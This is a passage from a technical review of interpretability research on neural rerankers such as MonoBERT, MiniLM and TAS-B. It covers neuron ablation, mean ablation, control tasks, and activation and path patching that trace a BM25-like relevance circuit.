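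The MiniLM results can be checked more strictly. In 2025, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff traced causal paths through a MiniLM reranker and identified matching heads, which link query tokens to the same or related tokens in the passage. Eight of the ten heads with the highest NIG scores were among them. The gradient score agrees well with a causal method that takes more compute, but the comparison covers only ten of the model's 144 heads, and Vast and colleagues made no such comparison for its 18,432 feed-forward neurons.

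## Removing the highest-scoring neurons

If MonoBERT depends on the neurons with high attribution scores, removing them should make its rankings worse. Vast and colleagues tested this on MonoBERT-large in their 2024 study. Removing one set of 221 neurons lowered the model's ranking score on web search by more than 40%. Removing the neurons that scored high on every dataset, which come closest to the idea of a relevance neuron, did far less damage.

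### The experiment on MonoBERT-large

The researchers zeroed every neuron in a chosen set and reranked without retraining the model. A full set holds 22, 221 or 2,212 neurons at the thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent, respectively.

The tests used the development set of MS MARCO and LoTTE, a benchmark with five domains: lifestyle, recreation, science, technology and writing. Neither test set was used to compute the attribution scores, so the neuron selection could not have been fitted to the test queries. For a sample of queries from each set, the model reranked every relevant passage together with 20 others retrieved by BM25.

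The result is the percentage drop in nDCG@10 from the intact model. This drop can't reach 100%, because even a random order scores above zero on average. With one relevant passage in a list of 21, random orders average 0.22. If the intact model scored 0.80 on such lists, a complete loss of ranking ability would be a drop of 73%. Vast and colleagues published only the percentages, so it is unclear how close the worst results come to chance.

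As a control, they removed the same number of random neurons from the same layers and averaged the results over 50 random draws. They do not say which attribution set they matched the control to, or whether the random neurons came from the same kinds of linear map. The kind of map could matter because the top neurons in the middle layers included no query or key units, while a uniform draw from a layer would take 22% of its neurons from those two maps.

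The table gives the loss in percent, with negative numbers for improvements. A dagger marks a significant loss on MS MARCO, and the number in brackets is how many of the five LoTTE domains had a significant change.

| Neurons removed | MS MARCO, 0.01% | MS MARCO, 0.1% | MS MARCO, 1% | LoTTE, 0.01% | LoTTE, 0.1% | LoTTE, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Relevant", from MS MARCO | 3.1 | 4.9 | 8.9 | −2.0 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
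| "Non-relevant", from MS MARCO | 2.4 | 42.9† | 52.1† | 2.2 | 35.6 (5) | 48.4 (5) |
| Fusion of both labels, MS MARCO | −0.6 | 29.3† | 37.4† | −2.2 | 18.0 (2) | 33.7 (4) |
| Fusion of both labels, all datasets | 0.1 | 2.3 | 11.2 | −0.7 | −2.3 | 9.8 (1) |
| "Relevant", shared by all datasets | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.7 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| "Non-relevant", shared by all datasets | 4.0 | 2.4 | 12.2 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
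| Fusion sets, shared by all datasets | 0.0 | 0.4 | −1.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −1.5 |
| Random, same layers | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

Removing random neurons had almost no effect, but removing the "non-relevant" set or the fusion set from MS MARCO did a great deal of damage. Vast and colleagues tested ten sets at three thresholds on six collections. Of these 180 comparisons, 21 were significant at the 5% level, and 20 of those came from the two MS MARCO sets. The other was in one domain for the fusion over all datasets, and it is weak evidence of an effect because about nine comparisons would pass by chance even if no removal had any effect. Removing the "relevant" set lowered performance by about 9% on both benchmarks at the largest threshold, but none of its losses was significant.

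The difference between the two labels is hard to explain. One possibility is that the "relevant" set contains many units like $k$ in the earlier example, which push every passage towards "relevant". Removing such a unit lowers all the scores together without changing the order of the passages.

It is also odd that removing the "non-relevant" set did more damage than removing the fusion set, which should be richer in units that tell relevant and non-relevant passages apart. If the losses reflected only damage to that ability, removing the fusion set should have done the most damage. Some of the units in the "non-relevant" set may therefore be ones the model needs for more general reasons.

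The losses also don't grow smoothly with the number of neurons removed. On MS MARCO, the loss was 2.4% after removing the first 22 "non-relevant" neurons, 42.9% after the first 221 and 52.1% after the first 2,212. Most of the loss occurs between the 23rd and the 221st neuron, although the first 22 have higher scores. That range may contain a few critical neurons, or the model may have spare capacity that runs out once enough neurons are gone. Removing the neurons in small groups, in different orders, would help distinguish these explanations.

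### The shared neurons matter less

At the 1% threshold, removing the "relevant" neurons that scored high on every dataset lowered performance by 3.7% on MS MARCO and not at all on LoTTE. Removing the shared "non-relevant" neurons lowered it by 12.2% and 8.7%, but neither drop was significant. Vast and colleagues base their claim that MonoBERT has neurons for relevance on these shared neurons, so removing them should have clearly lowered performance.

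The comparison puts the shared neurons at a disadvantage, because an intersection set labelled "1%" may hold far fewer than 2,212 neurons. Vast and colleagues do not give the sizes beside the losses, so a loss of 3.7% is hard to judge. It would be impressive from removing 50 neurons but not from removing 1,500. At 0.01%, removing the intersection of the fusion sets changed the score on each benchmark by less than a hundredth of a percent, so that set was probably empty.

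Set size cannot be the whole explanation, though. At 0.1%, both fusion sets contain 221 neurons, but removing the set from all datasets lowered performance on MS MARCO by 2.3%, compared with 29.3% for the set from MS MARCO alone.

Every shared "non-relevant" neuron is also in the MS MARCO set at the same threshold, because MS MARCO is one of the datasets in the intersection. At 0.1%, removing the whole MS MARCO set reduced performance by 42.9% on MS MARCO and 35.6% on LoTTE, while removing only the shared neurons reduced it by 2.4% and 3.3%. The large losses therefore depend on removing neurons outside the shared set, whatever its size.

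Those other neurons may not be specific to web search. Removing them also damaged the ranking in all five LoTTE domains, and the 0.1% cut-off is strict enough that a neuron ranked 200th on five datasets and 230th on the sixth drops out of the intersection. Noise in the scores would also push neurons out. Vast and colleagues list the limited number of relevance judgments, especially for non-relevant passages, among the weaknesses of their study, and a ranking based on few passages will miss some neurons that matter.

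Two more tests would make the comparison fairer. The first would remove the top neurons from the MS MARCO list, matching the number in the intersection, and compare the losses. The second would remove only the MS MARCO neurons outside the intersection. If the ranking still collapses, the shared neurons are not responsible for the large loss.

In their 2026 study of three rerankers, Vast and colleagues did not remove the top neurons they identified, although they still call their lists of these neurons "ablation schemes". Their ablations instead blocked attention between parts of the input. The newer pairwise scores should be better at finding neurons that discriminate, but nobody has yet tested the resulting sets by removing them. The study therefore provides no evidence that ranking in MiniLM and MonoBERT-base depends on the selected feed-forward neurons.

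### What setting a neuron to zero does

Zero is an arbitrary value for most of the units in the 2024 study. Suppose a value unit takes the values 5.1, 4.9 and 5.0 for the three lentil passages. The information that could help to rank them lies in a spread of 0.2. Setting the unit to zero removes this information, but it also shifts the unit by about 5, to a value that later layers may never have received in training. The total change has two parts:

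$$y(x)\to 0:\qquad -\,y(x)=-\big(y(x)-\bar y\big)-\bar y$$

The first part removes the variation in the unit's value between inputs, and the second removes its mean value $\bar y$. If the ranking gets worse, either part may be the cause.

Layer normalisation can spread the effect of zeroing a neuron to other units. If zeroing a few large coordinates halves the variance of a token's vector, the rescaling multiplies the remaining coordinates by about 1.4. Zero is a less arbitrary replacement value for hidden units of the feed-forward layers, because their values are normally close to zero when they are inactive.

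Zeroing random neurons did not harm the ranking, so the intervention isn't destructive in itself. But zeroing may change the activations of high-scoring neurons more than those of random ones, because NIG favours neurons whose activation changes a lot between padding and real text. A better control would draw random neurons with similarly large activations.

The NIG score and the zeroing test also involve different changes in a neuron's value. If the value unit above is at 5.0 on padding, its NIG score for the first passage is based on a change of 0.1, but zeroing the unit changes it by 5.1. Resetting neurons to their padding values instead would test the same change that the score is based on.

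The usual remedy is mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a set of inputs, so only the first part of the change remains. Wang and colleagues used mean values when they froze most of RoBERTa's neurons. In a reranker, the choice of average affects what the experiment can show. Averaging over all texts removes everything the neuron carries about the query and the passage, while averaging over the candidates for one query keeps what they have in common and removes only what could help to rank them, which is closer to the question of relevance. Averaging separately for [CLS], the query and the passage would also make sense, since these tokens play different roles.

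Mean ablation can do as much damage as zeroing. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, compared the two on 90 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a generative language model. Setting the neurons to zero, fixing them at their mean over a response, and fixing them at their value for the first generated token each reduced accuracy to zero on four benchmarks. Ji and colleagues conclude that the model needs the neurons' exact values at each token. The mean and first-token replacements each use a single value at every position, so they would also fail for a neuron that is extreme at a few tokens and ordinary elsewhere. In a reranker, using a separate mean for each part of the input would reduce that problem.

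### When other components compensate

Neurons may contribute to a reranker's output even if removing them reduces performance only slightly. Other components may carry the same information, or later layers may compensate for the loss. Layer normalisation can also compensate, because when removing one source of a signal shrinks the vector, normalisation amplifies the remaining sources.

MonoBERT shows signs of such redundancy. When Vast and colleagues looked for the smallest set of attention transfers that preserves the predictions, they struggled to make it sparse for MonoBERT-large and, to a lesser extent, for MonoBERT-base. They suspect that the models have more parameters than they need and learn several ways of doing the same thing. If so, removing the shared relevance neurons one group at a time will make their role look smaller than it is.

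Removing groups of neurons together can reveal the redundancy. If removing group A lowers performance by 3%, removing group B lowers it by 3%, and removing both lowers it by 40%, each group can largely replace the other. The jump from 2.4% to 42.9% in the "non-relevant" set would fit this pattern. However, the 2024 experiment only enlarged the sets in descending order of score, so it did not measure the effect of removing the later neurons alone.

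### Units that every task needs

A large loss is also ambiguous, because some units are so important to a network that removing them ruins everything it does, including ranking. BERT models have a few outlier dimensions, which are coordinates of the token vector with far larger values than the rest across many layers and inputs. Removing them can disrupt the model on unrelated tasks. The attention-output and second feed-forward maps write directly to these coordinates, and the 2024 study counted the outputs of both maps as neurons. Vast and colleagues do not report whether any of their top neurons feed an outlier dimension.

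The random control used by Vast and colleagues could easily have missed a few critical neurons. Suppose that three of the 221,184 neurons are critical and that removing any of them lowers performance by 40%. A random set of 1% of the neurons would contain at least one of the three about 3% of the time, or in one or two of 50 draws. That would raise the average loss by only about 1.2 percentage points. If each set held 0.1% of the neurons, the chance that all 50 would miss the critical ones is 86%. These figures assume uniform draws over the whole model, and matching by layer would change them somewhat. The average of 50 draws is therefore weak evidence about rare critical neurons. The worst draw would be more informative, but the paper does not report it.

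Ji and colleagues looked for such units in large language models and called them keystone neurons. They used four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks, and recorded the average size of every neuron's activation during the response. In each linear map, they selected the neurons that were among the most active for all four prompts. They then ranked these neurons and zeroed a growing share of them until the model's abilities collapsed.

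Ji and colleagues enlarged the set of removed neurons until performance collapsed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this took 90 neurons, or 0.0072% of the total. Accuracy fell from 71% to zero on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 50% to zero on the mathematics benchmark. Removing 90 random neurons left accuracy at 71% and 49%. The collapse is partly built into the method, but the small number of neurons required is surprising.

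Guessing on MMLU gives about 25% accuracy, so a model that scores zero has stopped producing usable answers, which doesn't mean it has lost its knowledge. In another model, Qwen3-8B, removing 126 keystone neurons also reduced accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks. But the model's perplexity on web text, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, so much of its grasp of language had survived. Random removal also harmed this model, reducing its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark from 94% to 64%.

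Keystone neurons would pass two of the tests that researchers have applied to relevance neurons. They recur across entirely different prompts, with sets that overlapped by 74% to 97%, depending on the model. Removing them also damages performance on every benchmark in the study, so someone who studied only one of these tasks could easily mistake them for neurons dedicated to it. The models in the study generate text and are mostly much larger than BERT, so MonoBERT may not have keystone neurons of the same kind. But showing that its relevance neurons recur, and that removing them does damage, does not rule out that they are keystone neurons.

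### A control task

Measuring the model on a task that does not involve relevance, with the same neurons removed, helps show whether those neurons are selective for ranking. If ranking performance falls by 40% and control task performance by 2%, the neurons are selective for ranking or something close to it. If both fall sharply, they are more like keystone neurons, which many tasks depend on. The evidence for selectivity is stronger if removing the top neurons for the control task damages that task but leaves ranking largely intact. This second test helps rule out the possibility that the control task is just easier to perform with a damaged model.

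MonoBERT outputs only a relevance score, so testing it on a control task takes extra work. One option is to train a small classifier to recognise parts of speech from the model's token vectors, then check whether the classifier still works on the vectors the model produces without the highest-scoring neurons. Another is to remove the same neurons from the original BERT-large and test how well it fills in masked words. MonoBERT is fine-tuned from BERT-large, so their neurons correspond one to one, although fine-tuning may have changed what the neurons do.

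The control task limits the conclusion. A neuron that detects shared words would look specific to relevance if the control were part-of-speech tagging, because tagging does not require matching a query to a passage. Judging whether two sentences are paraphrases would be a stricter control, since it also depends on matching but does not involve answering a query.

Researchers have used this kind of comparison outside search. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman looked for neurons that respond to emotion in speech, intervened on them while three models were running, and reported emotion-specific effects. According to Ji and colleagues, Song and colleagues' earlier interventions on task-specific neurons also mainly affected the intended task. So neurons in some networks can be selective enough to pass a control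 task, but it is still unknown whether the relevance neurons of MonoBERT-large are.

### Neurons that make a ranker vulnerable

A study from 2026 removed feed-forward hidden units from a MonoBERT model, though it selected them for a different purpose. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Hardening Everything*, wanted to protect rerankers against adversarial passages, which someone has altered slightly, for example with synonyms, to move them up the ranking. They gave the model 500 pairs of original and altered passages and scored each neuron by

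$$V_i=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|m_i(q,d)-m_i(q,d_{\mathrm{adv}})\big|\cdot\Big|\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}\Big|\,\Big]$$

The first factor is the change in the neuron's activation when the altered passage replaces the original, and the second is how sensitive the ranking loss is to the neuron. High-scoring neurons often activate on the same passages, so the researchers picked neurons one at a time and accepted somewhat lower scores to avoid near-duplicates. Vast and colleagues' top-t% sets were not filtered this way and may contain many redundant neurons.

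Liu and colleagues edited 128 neurons, which would be 0.13% of the hidden units in MonoBERT-large. They adjusted the incoming weights so that the neurons respond to an altered passage much as they do to the original. They compared this with masking the neurons. The table shows the results on MS MARCO for attacks written with the help of a language model. The ranking measure is the mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage), multiplied by 100. An attack succeeds if the altered passage ranks higher than the original.

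| Model | Mean reciprocal rank, unaltered passages | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 38.3 | 97.4% |
| 128 neurons adjusted | 38.2 | 41.8% |
| 128 neurons masked | 37.2 | 46.9% |

Masking prevented about half of the attacks and lowered performance on unaltered passages by 1.1 points, a relative loss of 3%. Liu and colleagues write that masking severely degrades performance because the neurons still have useful functions. A 3% loss is small to call severe, but it is in the expected direction. They don't report masking random neurons for comparison, so it is unclear how much of either effect depends on these particular 128 neurons.

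The result shows why researchers should not label a neuron by the property they were searching for. Liu and colleagues searched for neurons linked to vulnerability, and the ones they found apparently also help to rank ordinary passages. A search for relevance could have found some of the same neurons, which would then have been labelled relevance neurons.

### An audit of the selection methods

Vast and colleagues removed only the highest-scoring neurons. If a ranking is accurate, the model should also keep working when the lowest-scoring ones are removed. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested removal from the top and the bottom of the ranking for seven selection methods on five language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. As in the 2024 study of MonoBERT, the neurons are outputs of linear maps and were set to zero without retraining.

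They ranked the neurons with 128 short text samples, removed the lowest or highest 30% and measured perplexity. They also checked the stability of each ranking by repeating it with only eight of the samples. A rank correlation of 1 means that the order stayed exactly the same. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Selection method | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
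|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Weight size times input size | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.4 million |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 8.3 million |
| Consensus of the last two | 0.945 | 66 | 1.5 million |

The two most stable methods were the worst at finding dispensable neurons. They put neurons that are critical to the model at the bottom of the list, and their rankings were almost the same with eight samples as with 128. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B. A method can easily be stable if it measures something that hardly depends on the text, such as the size of a neuron's weights. Recurrence across datasets therefore isn't enough to show that a set of relevance neurons is important.

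The audit is mostly encouraging for NIG, since integrated gradients did much better than the simple measures. However, the audit used general language modelling and removed a far larger share of neurons than the 1% removed in MonoBERT.

The last column of the table shows why removing only the top neurons is a weak way to compare the methods. Removing the highest-scoring 30% destroyed the model whichever method assigned the scores, and the results differ by a factor of nine at most, compared with more than 5,000 when the lowest-scoring 30% were removed. For MonoBERT, it would be useful to know how many low-scoring neurons can be removed before the rankings get worse.

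The audit also shows how much the choice of layers can matter. Eswar and colleagues removed random neurons from the same layers instead of the neurons that relevance propagation had ranked lowest. Perplexity was 459 with the random neurons removed and 830 with the method's own selection removed. Here the method had found expendable layers, but its choice of neurons within them was worse than random. For integrated gradients, the same change raised perplexity from 98 to 1,301, so that method had picked the right neurons as well as the right layers.

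Eswar and colleagues argue that unnatural activations cannot explain their results, because both removals zero the same number of neurons and any general disruption cancels out when they compare the two. This holds only if the disruption is equally large at both ends of the list. Zeroing a neuron disrupts the model more when the neuron's typical value is large, and such neurons may well be concentrated at one end. The comparison makes general disruption a less likely explanation but does not replace mean ablation.

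In a second experiment, Eswar and colleagues looked for neurons whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation each identified a set that had this effect when removed, while removing random neurons from the same layers did not. The two sets shared few neurons, so they conclude that the behaviour is redundant in the network and that neither set is its unique mechanism. If relevance is similarly redundant in a reranker, two studies could identify different neurons and both be right about the effect of removing them.

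## Tracing a relevance circuit by patching

Patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another, almost identical input. If the two inputs differ in a single word, any change in the score comes from the information the component carries about that word. This makes patching more specific than switching a component off, which shows whether a ranking depends on the component but little about what it does. Researchers have used patching on a MiniLM reranker to trace the steps from matching words to a relevance score.

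### One extra word

Take the query "how long do cooked lentils keep in the fridge" and the passage "In a sealed jar, lentils last about five days." Make two versions of the passage, one with an extra "lentils" at the end and one with the filler word "a" there instead. The filler keeps the two versions the same length, so all their other words stay in the same positions. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, adapted activation patching to such pairs. It takes three runs:

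1. Run the model on the version with the filler (the baseline) and record the score.
2. Run it on the version with the extra "lentils", record the score and store all activations.
3. Run it on the baseline again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the stored value.

The result is the share of the score difference that the replacement restores:

$$\text{impact}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{extra word}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

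Suppose the logit is 1.0 for the baseline, 3.0 with the extra word and 1.8 after patching one head. That head's impact is (1.8 − 1.0)/(3.0 − 1.0) = 0.4. The impact can exceed 1, or be negative if the patch lowers the logit.

Ablation removes everything a component does, including work unrelated to the query. Patching changes only what differs between the two passages. It also avoids much of the arbitrariness of setting a neuron to zero, because the inserted value is one the model computes on a similar text. A high impact means that the component can pass on the effect of the extra word by itself while the rest of the network runs on the baseline, but it does not show that the component is necessary.

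Patching takes a lot of compute because each component needs its own run on each pair. Patching MiniLM's 144 heads on 10,000 pairs takes 1.44 million runs, and patching its 18,432 feed-forward neurons one by one would take 184 million. This is one reason patching studies mostly focus on heads.

Activation patching also doesn't show which route an effect takes. If patching head 4.9 raises the score, its output may have reached the classifier directly or through later components. (Head 4.9 is head 9 in layer 4. Both counts start at 0, so MiniLM's last layer is layer 11.) Path patching isolates one connection, from a sender to a receiver. To test whether head 4.9 passes information about the extra "lentils" directly to head 10.1, the researcher first runs the model on both passages and stores the activations. In a third run, on the baseline passage, the researcher gives head 4.9 its value from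 the other passage, recomputes head 10.1, and freezes every other component at its baseline value. A fourth run, again on the baseline, uses this new value for head 10.1 and recomputes everything after it. Any change in the score must be due to the direct connection between the two heads.

MiniLM has 9,504 pairs of heads in which the first is in an earlier layer than the second. Testing every pair of heads on 2,000 passage pairs would take about 38 million runs. Researchers therefore work backwards. They find the heads that directly affect the score, then the heads that feed those, and ignore the rest.

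### BM25 and its counterparts in MiniLM

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, traced a MiniLM cross-encoder in this way and concluded that it computes a semantic variant of BM25. The BM25 score of a passage $d$ for a query $q$ is

$$\sum_{t\in q}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{\mathrm{TF}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\mathrm{TF}(t,d)+k_1\big(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\mathrm{avgdl}}\big)}$$

TF is the number of times the term occurs in the passage. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is high for terms that occur in few passages of the collection, so "lentils" counts for more than "how". The constant $k_1$ controls saturation, the diminishing return from repeating a word. With $k_1=1.2$ and a passage of average length, the fraction is 1 for one occurrence, 1.38 for two and 1.57 for three, and it cannot exceed 2.2. The constant $b$ sets how much the score is reduced when a passage is longer than the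 average, avgdl.

| Part of BM25 | Proposed counterpart in MiniLM | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Term frequency | 13 matching heads: three in layer 8 (8.0, 8.1, 8.8), two each in layers 5 and 6 (5.7, 5.9, 6.3, 6.5), and one each in layers 0 to 4 and 7 (0.8, 1.7, 2.1, 3.1, 4.9, 7.9) | path patching, ablation |
| Saturation ($k_1$) | the same heads | attention weights |
| Passage length ($b$) | the same heads | attention weights, with conflicting reports |
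| Term rarity (IDF) | the strongest component of the embedding matrix | correlation, editing |
| Weighted sum over terms | four relevance scoring heads: 10.1, 10.4, 10.7, 10.10 | path patching, attention weights |
| None | two query contextualization heads: 8.10, 9.11 | path patching, attention weights |

To find these components, Lu and colleagues used about 10,000 query-passage pairs from MS MARCO to make two sets of altered passages. In the first, they appended a query term. In the second, they appended whichever of 20 related words suggested by GPT-4o had the embedding closest to the query term's. For a passage about Quebec, the first set adds "Quebec" and the second adds "Toronto". They then ran path patching on 2,000 random pairs from the two sets.

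Four heads in layer 10 had by far the largest direct effect on the score. Across all heads, the effects for exact and related words had a correlation of 0.99, although exact matches moved the score more. In these four heads, the [CLS] token takes its information from the query tokens, which the heads divide by rarity. Head 10.1 concentrates on the rarest words, head 10.10 on the most common, and heads 10.4 and 10.7 on those in between. The study's preprint, *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025), reports a correlation between attention and IDF of 0.88 for head 10.1, about 0.8 for heads 10.4 and 10.7, and 0.21 for head 10.10.

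The comparison with BM25 is plausible because an attention head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors. If the weight for each query token follows its rarity and the value vector carries how well the passage matches that token, the sum has the form of rarity times frequency, added up over the query. Unlike BM25's rarity weights, attention weights must add up to 1, so a query with many rare words gets no larger total weight than a query with few. This doesn't affect the ranking of passages for a single query.

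This reading requires rarity and frequency to reach the scoring heads separately. Lu and colleagues found that patching from the matching heads into the scoring heads' query vectors changed almost nothing, and inferred that the matching heads don't supply the rarity information. That test covers only the query vector at [CLS]. The attention weights also depend on the key vector at each query token, and information about a particular token would naturally enter through its key.

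The two query contextualization heads sit between the matching heads and the scoring heads. In these two heads, every query token attends mostly to one or two rare query words, so the match for "lentils" would also reach the positions of "how" and "long". BM25 has no similar step because it scores each term separately.

### What the matching heads compute

Lu and colleagues identified the matching heads by patching and then examined their attention. Query tokens attended most to copies of themselves in the passage and somewhat to related words. The correlation between attention and embedding similarity across query-passage token pairs averaged 0.50 in these 13 heads and 0.13 in the others. Summing a query token's attention over the passage therefore gives a rough "soft" term frequency that also counts related words.

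A correlation of 0.50 means that similarity accounts for about a quarter of the variation in attention, so these heads respond to other things as well. The word "semantic" also overstates what was measured, which is the similarity between word embeddings. Toronto and Quebec may have similar embeddings, but a passage about Toronto may not help someone who asks about Quebec.

To test whether the model depends on the matching heads, Lu and colleagues replaced the heads' activations with mean values. The average logit fell from 5.1 to −4.4 for passages with an extra query term (a drop in probability from 0.99 to 0.01) and from −2.0 to −4.6 for passages with an extra related word. These effects are large, but Lu and colleagues did not report the same ablation for 13 other heads from the same layers, and they measured the effect on scores but not on ranking.

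To test saturation, they had GPT-4o write five sentences about a query term, each beginning with a pronoun, and then replaced the pronouns with the term one sentence at a time. In most matching heads, attention to the term rose sharply at its first occurrence and much less after that, as BM25 would predict.

However, softmax attention produces this pattern by itself. Suppose a query token has the same attention score $s$ with each of $n$ copies of a word, and the exponentials of its scores with all other tokens add up to $R$. The total weight on the copies is

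$$\frac{n\,e^{s}}{n\,e^{s}+R}=\frac{n}{n+R\,e^{-s}}$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the BM25 fraction, with $R\,e^{-s}$ in place of the term that contains $k_1$. Any head that matches words will show some saturation, whether or not training on relevance favoured it, so the saturation curve is weak evidence for a specially learned mechanism. The formula may help explain why a transformer ends up resembling BM25.

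The same formula predicts that longer passages leave less weight for the matches, because every added token increases $R$. Lu and colleagues tested this by appending up to five irrelevant sentences. They report in the main text that attention falls as the passage grows, but in the appendix that attention to all passage tokens rises while the relevance score falls. The appendix also suggests that later parts of the model disentangle the mixed signal. This contradiction leaves the length part of the BM25 analogy unproven.

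### Term rarity as a direction

The embedding matrix $W_E$ holds one vector for each of the 30,522 entries in MiniLM's vocabulary. Singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple layers, ordered by strength:

$$W_E=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{T}$$

Each $u_i$ has one number per vocabulary entry, and each $v_i$ is a direction in the space of token vectors. Lu and colleagues found that the numbers in the strongest component, $U_0$, had a correlation of −0.71 with IDF, a measure of how rare a word is, in MS MARCO. A word's position along the corresponding direction therefore accounts for about half the variation in IDF.

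The researchers edited the direction to test whether the model uses it, since a correlation alone does not show this. For a query such as "computer science department number", they made one artificial passage that repeated "computer" and another that repeated "science". They scaled the entry for "computer" in $U_0$ by factors of up to 40. Making the word appear rarer raised the score of the "computer" passage more than that of the "science" passage, and making it appear more common had the opposite effect. The trend reversed slightly at some factors. In head 10.1, the attention from [CLS] to the edited word changed with the score, which links the direction to the scoring heads.

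They also tried the edit on offensive words, using 17,537 passages whose scores rose when such words were inserted. After they made the words appear extremely common to the model, the altered passage ranked below the clean one in 80% of cases, and nDCG fell by only 1.4%. The edit affects only texts that contain the edited words, so the small loss is less impressive than it looks. Still, the experiment supports the claim that a single direction controls much of a word's weight.

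Edits by a factor of 40, or 1,200 in the second experiment, move the embedding far from anything in the model's training. A large edit along almost any direction might change the score, and the study reports no comparison with edits of equal size along other directions. The match between the sign of the edit and the sign of the effect is therefore better evidence than the size of the effect.

### How much of the score the circuit predicts

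If the account is right, its parts should be enough to predict the model's scores. Lu and colleagues fitted a linear regression on each query token's rarity value from $U_0$, its attention sums from the 13 matching heads, and the product of the two. On MS MARCO queries of up to five tokens, the predictions for unseen examples had a correlation of 0.82 with MiniLM's actual scores, compared with 0.42 for BM25.

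They then fitted separate regressions for longer queries on 12 other datasets, using the ten passages that BM25 ranked highest. Spearman correlation compares the order of the passages instead of their scores.

| | Correlation with MiniLM's scores (median) | Spearman correlation (median) | nDCG@10 (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM itself | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Regression on the circuit | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
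| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Regression on random inputs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

A correlation of 0.82 leaves a third of the variation in the scores unexplained. The regression reaches 88% of MiniLM's nDCG, but random inputs already reach 69%, so it recovers a little over 60% of MiniLM's gain over random inputs. MiniLM itself ranked slightly worse than BM25 on these lists, so the results can show that the regression imitates MiniLM, but not that it explains why cross-encoders usually rank better than BM25.

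The comparison with BM25 is also biased in the circuit's favour. The regression learned its coefficients from MiniLM's scores and used attention weights from inside MiniLM, while BM25 had only two constants to adjust. Attention sums from 13 other heads would be a more demanding comparison, as would a regression without the products. If that regression predicted the scores equally well, the data would support the claim that MiniLM uses both rarity and matching, but not that it multiplies them as BM25 does.

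Lu and colleagues suggest that the missing third of the variation comes from nonlinear effects, components they did not examine, and knowledge from pre-training. That third could account for most of the difference between a good answer and a hard negative. In the first lentil example, passages A and B both contain many of the query's words or related ones, so a BM25-like circuit would have trouble separating the answer from the advice on dry lentils.

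### Constructed passages favour a BM25-like answer

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Lu and colleagues based each change to a passage on a part of BM25, so the search was bound to find any components that handle term frequency, saturation or length. A head that detects whether the passage gives a duration would receive almost the same evidence from both versions of the lentil passage, so patching it would change little.

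The 10,000 pairs came from the earlier study by Chen and colleagues, who started with about 6,800 queries and kept the 100 whose scores changed most when they added or removed a query term. This makes the effect of patching easier to see, but it also selects the queries for which term frequency matters most. The regression results on 12 other datasets partly address this concern, because those queries were not chosen that way.

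Still, the design did not guarantee the result, because the effect of an extra word could have been spread evenly over all heads, and a regression on 13 of them could have failed. The experiments show that MiniLM has a BM25-like pathway. To learn how much its relevance scores depend on that pathway, one would need pairs of passages that match the query's words equally well but differ in relevance. For example, "Cooked lentils keep five days in the fridge" and "Cooked lentils keep their shape in the fridge" contain the same query words, but only the first answers the question. Patching between such passages would reveal components that the BM25-based pairs cannot.

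### Term frequency in TAS-B

Chen and colleagues developed their method on TAS-B, a bi-encoder with 6 layers of 12 heads. TAS-B encodes the query and the passage separately and scores the pair by the dot product of the two vectors. It has no access to the query while it processes the passage, so its heads can only detect that a word occurs more than once in the passage.

When Chen and colleagues appended a query term, heads 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8 stood out. Patching all four together restored more than the full effect of the added term. In heads 0.9 and 1.6, the added term attended mainly to its earlier occurrences, a pattern absent from the two later heads. Ablation lowered the scores considerably, even when the researchers replaced each head's output with its mean over the candidate passages for the same query, so the drop is less likely to be caused by unnatural values.

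The heads mattered for the top tenth of each query's passages and hardly at all for the bottom tenth. They also didn't stand out when Chen and colleagues removed a term instead of adding one. The researchers concluded that the heads amplify relevance when other signs of it are present.

Two groups repeated the experiments, both using TAS-B and the original study's 100 queries. Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, also examined Spanish, Chinese and passage length. Van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, also examined saturation. A dash means the study reported no result for individual heads.

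| Change to the passage | Chen and colleagues | Savolainen and colleagues | Van Marken and Petcu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query term added at the end | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3, 3.8 | the same four | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 |
| Query term added at the start | – | effects near zero; three of the four heads have the lowest | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3, with negative effects |
| Query term removed | none stand out | – | left out as unreliable |
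| Term added in Spanish or Chinese | – | none stand out | – |
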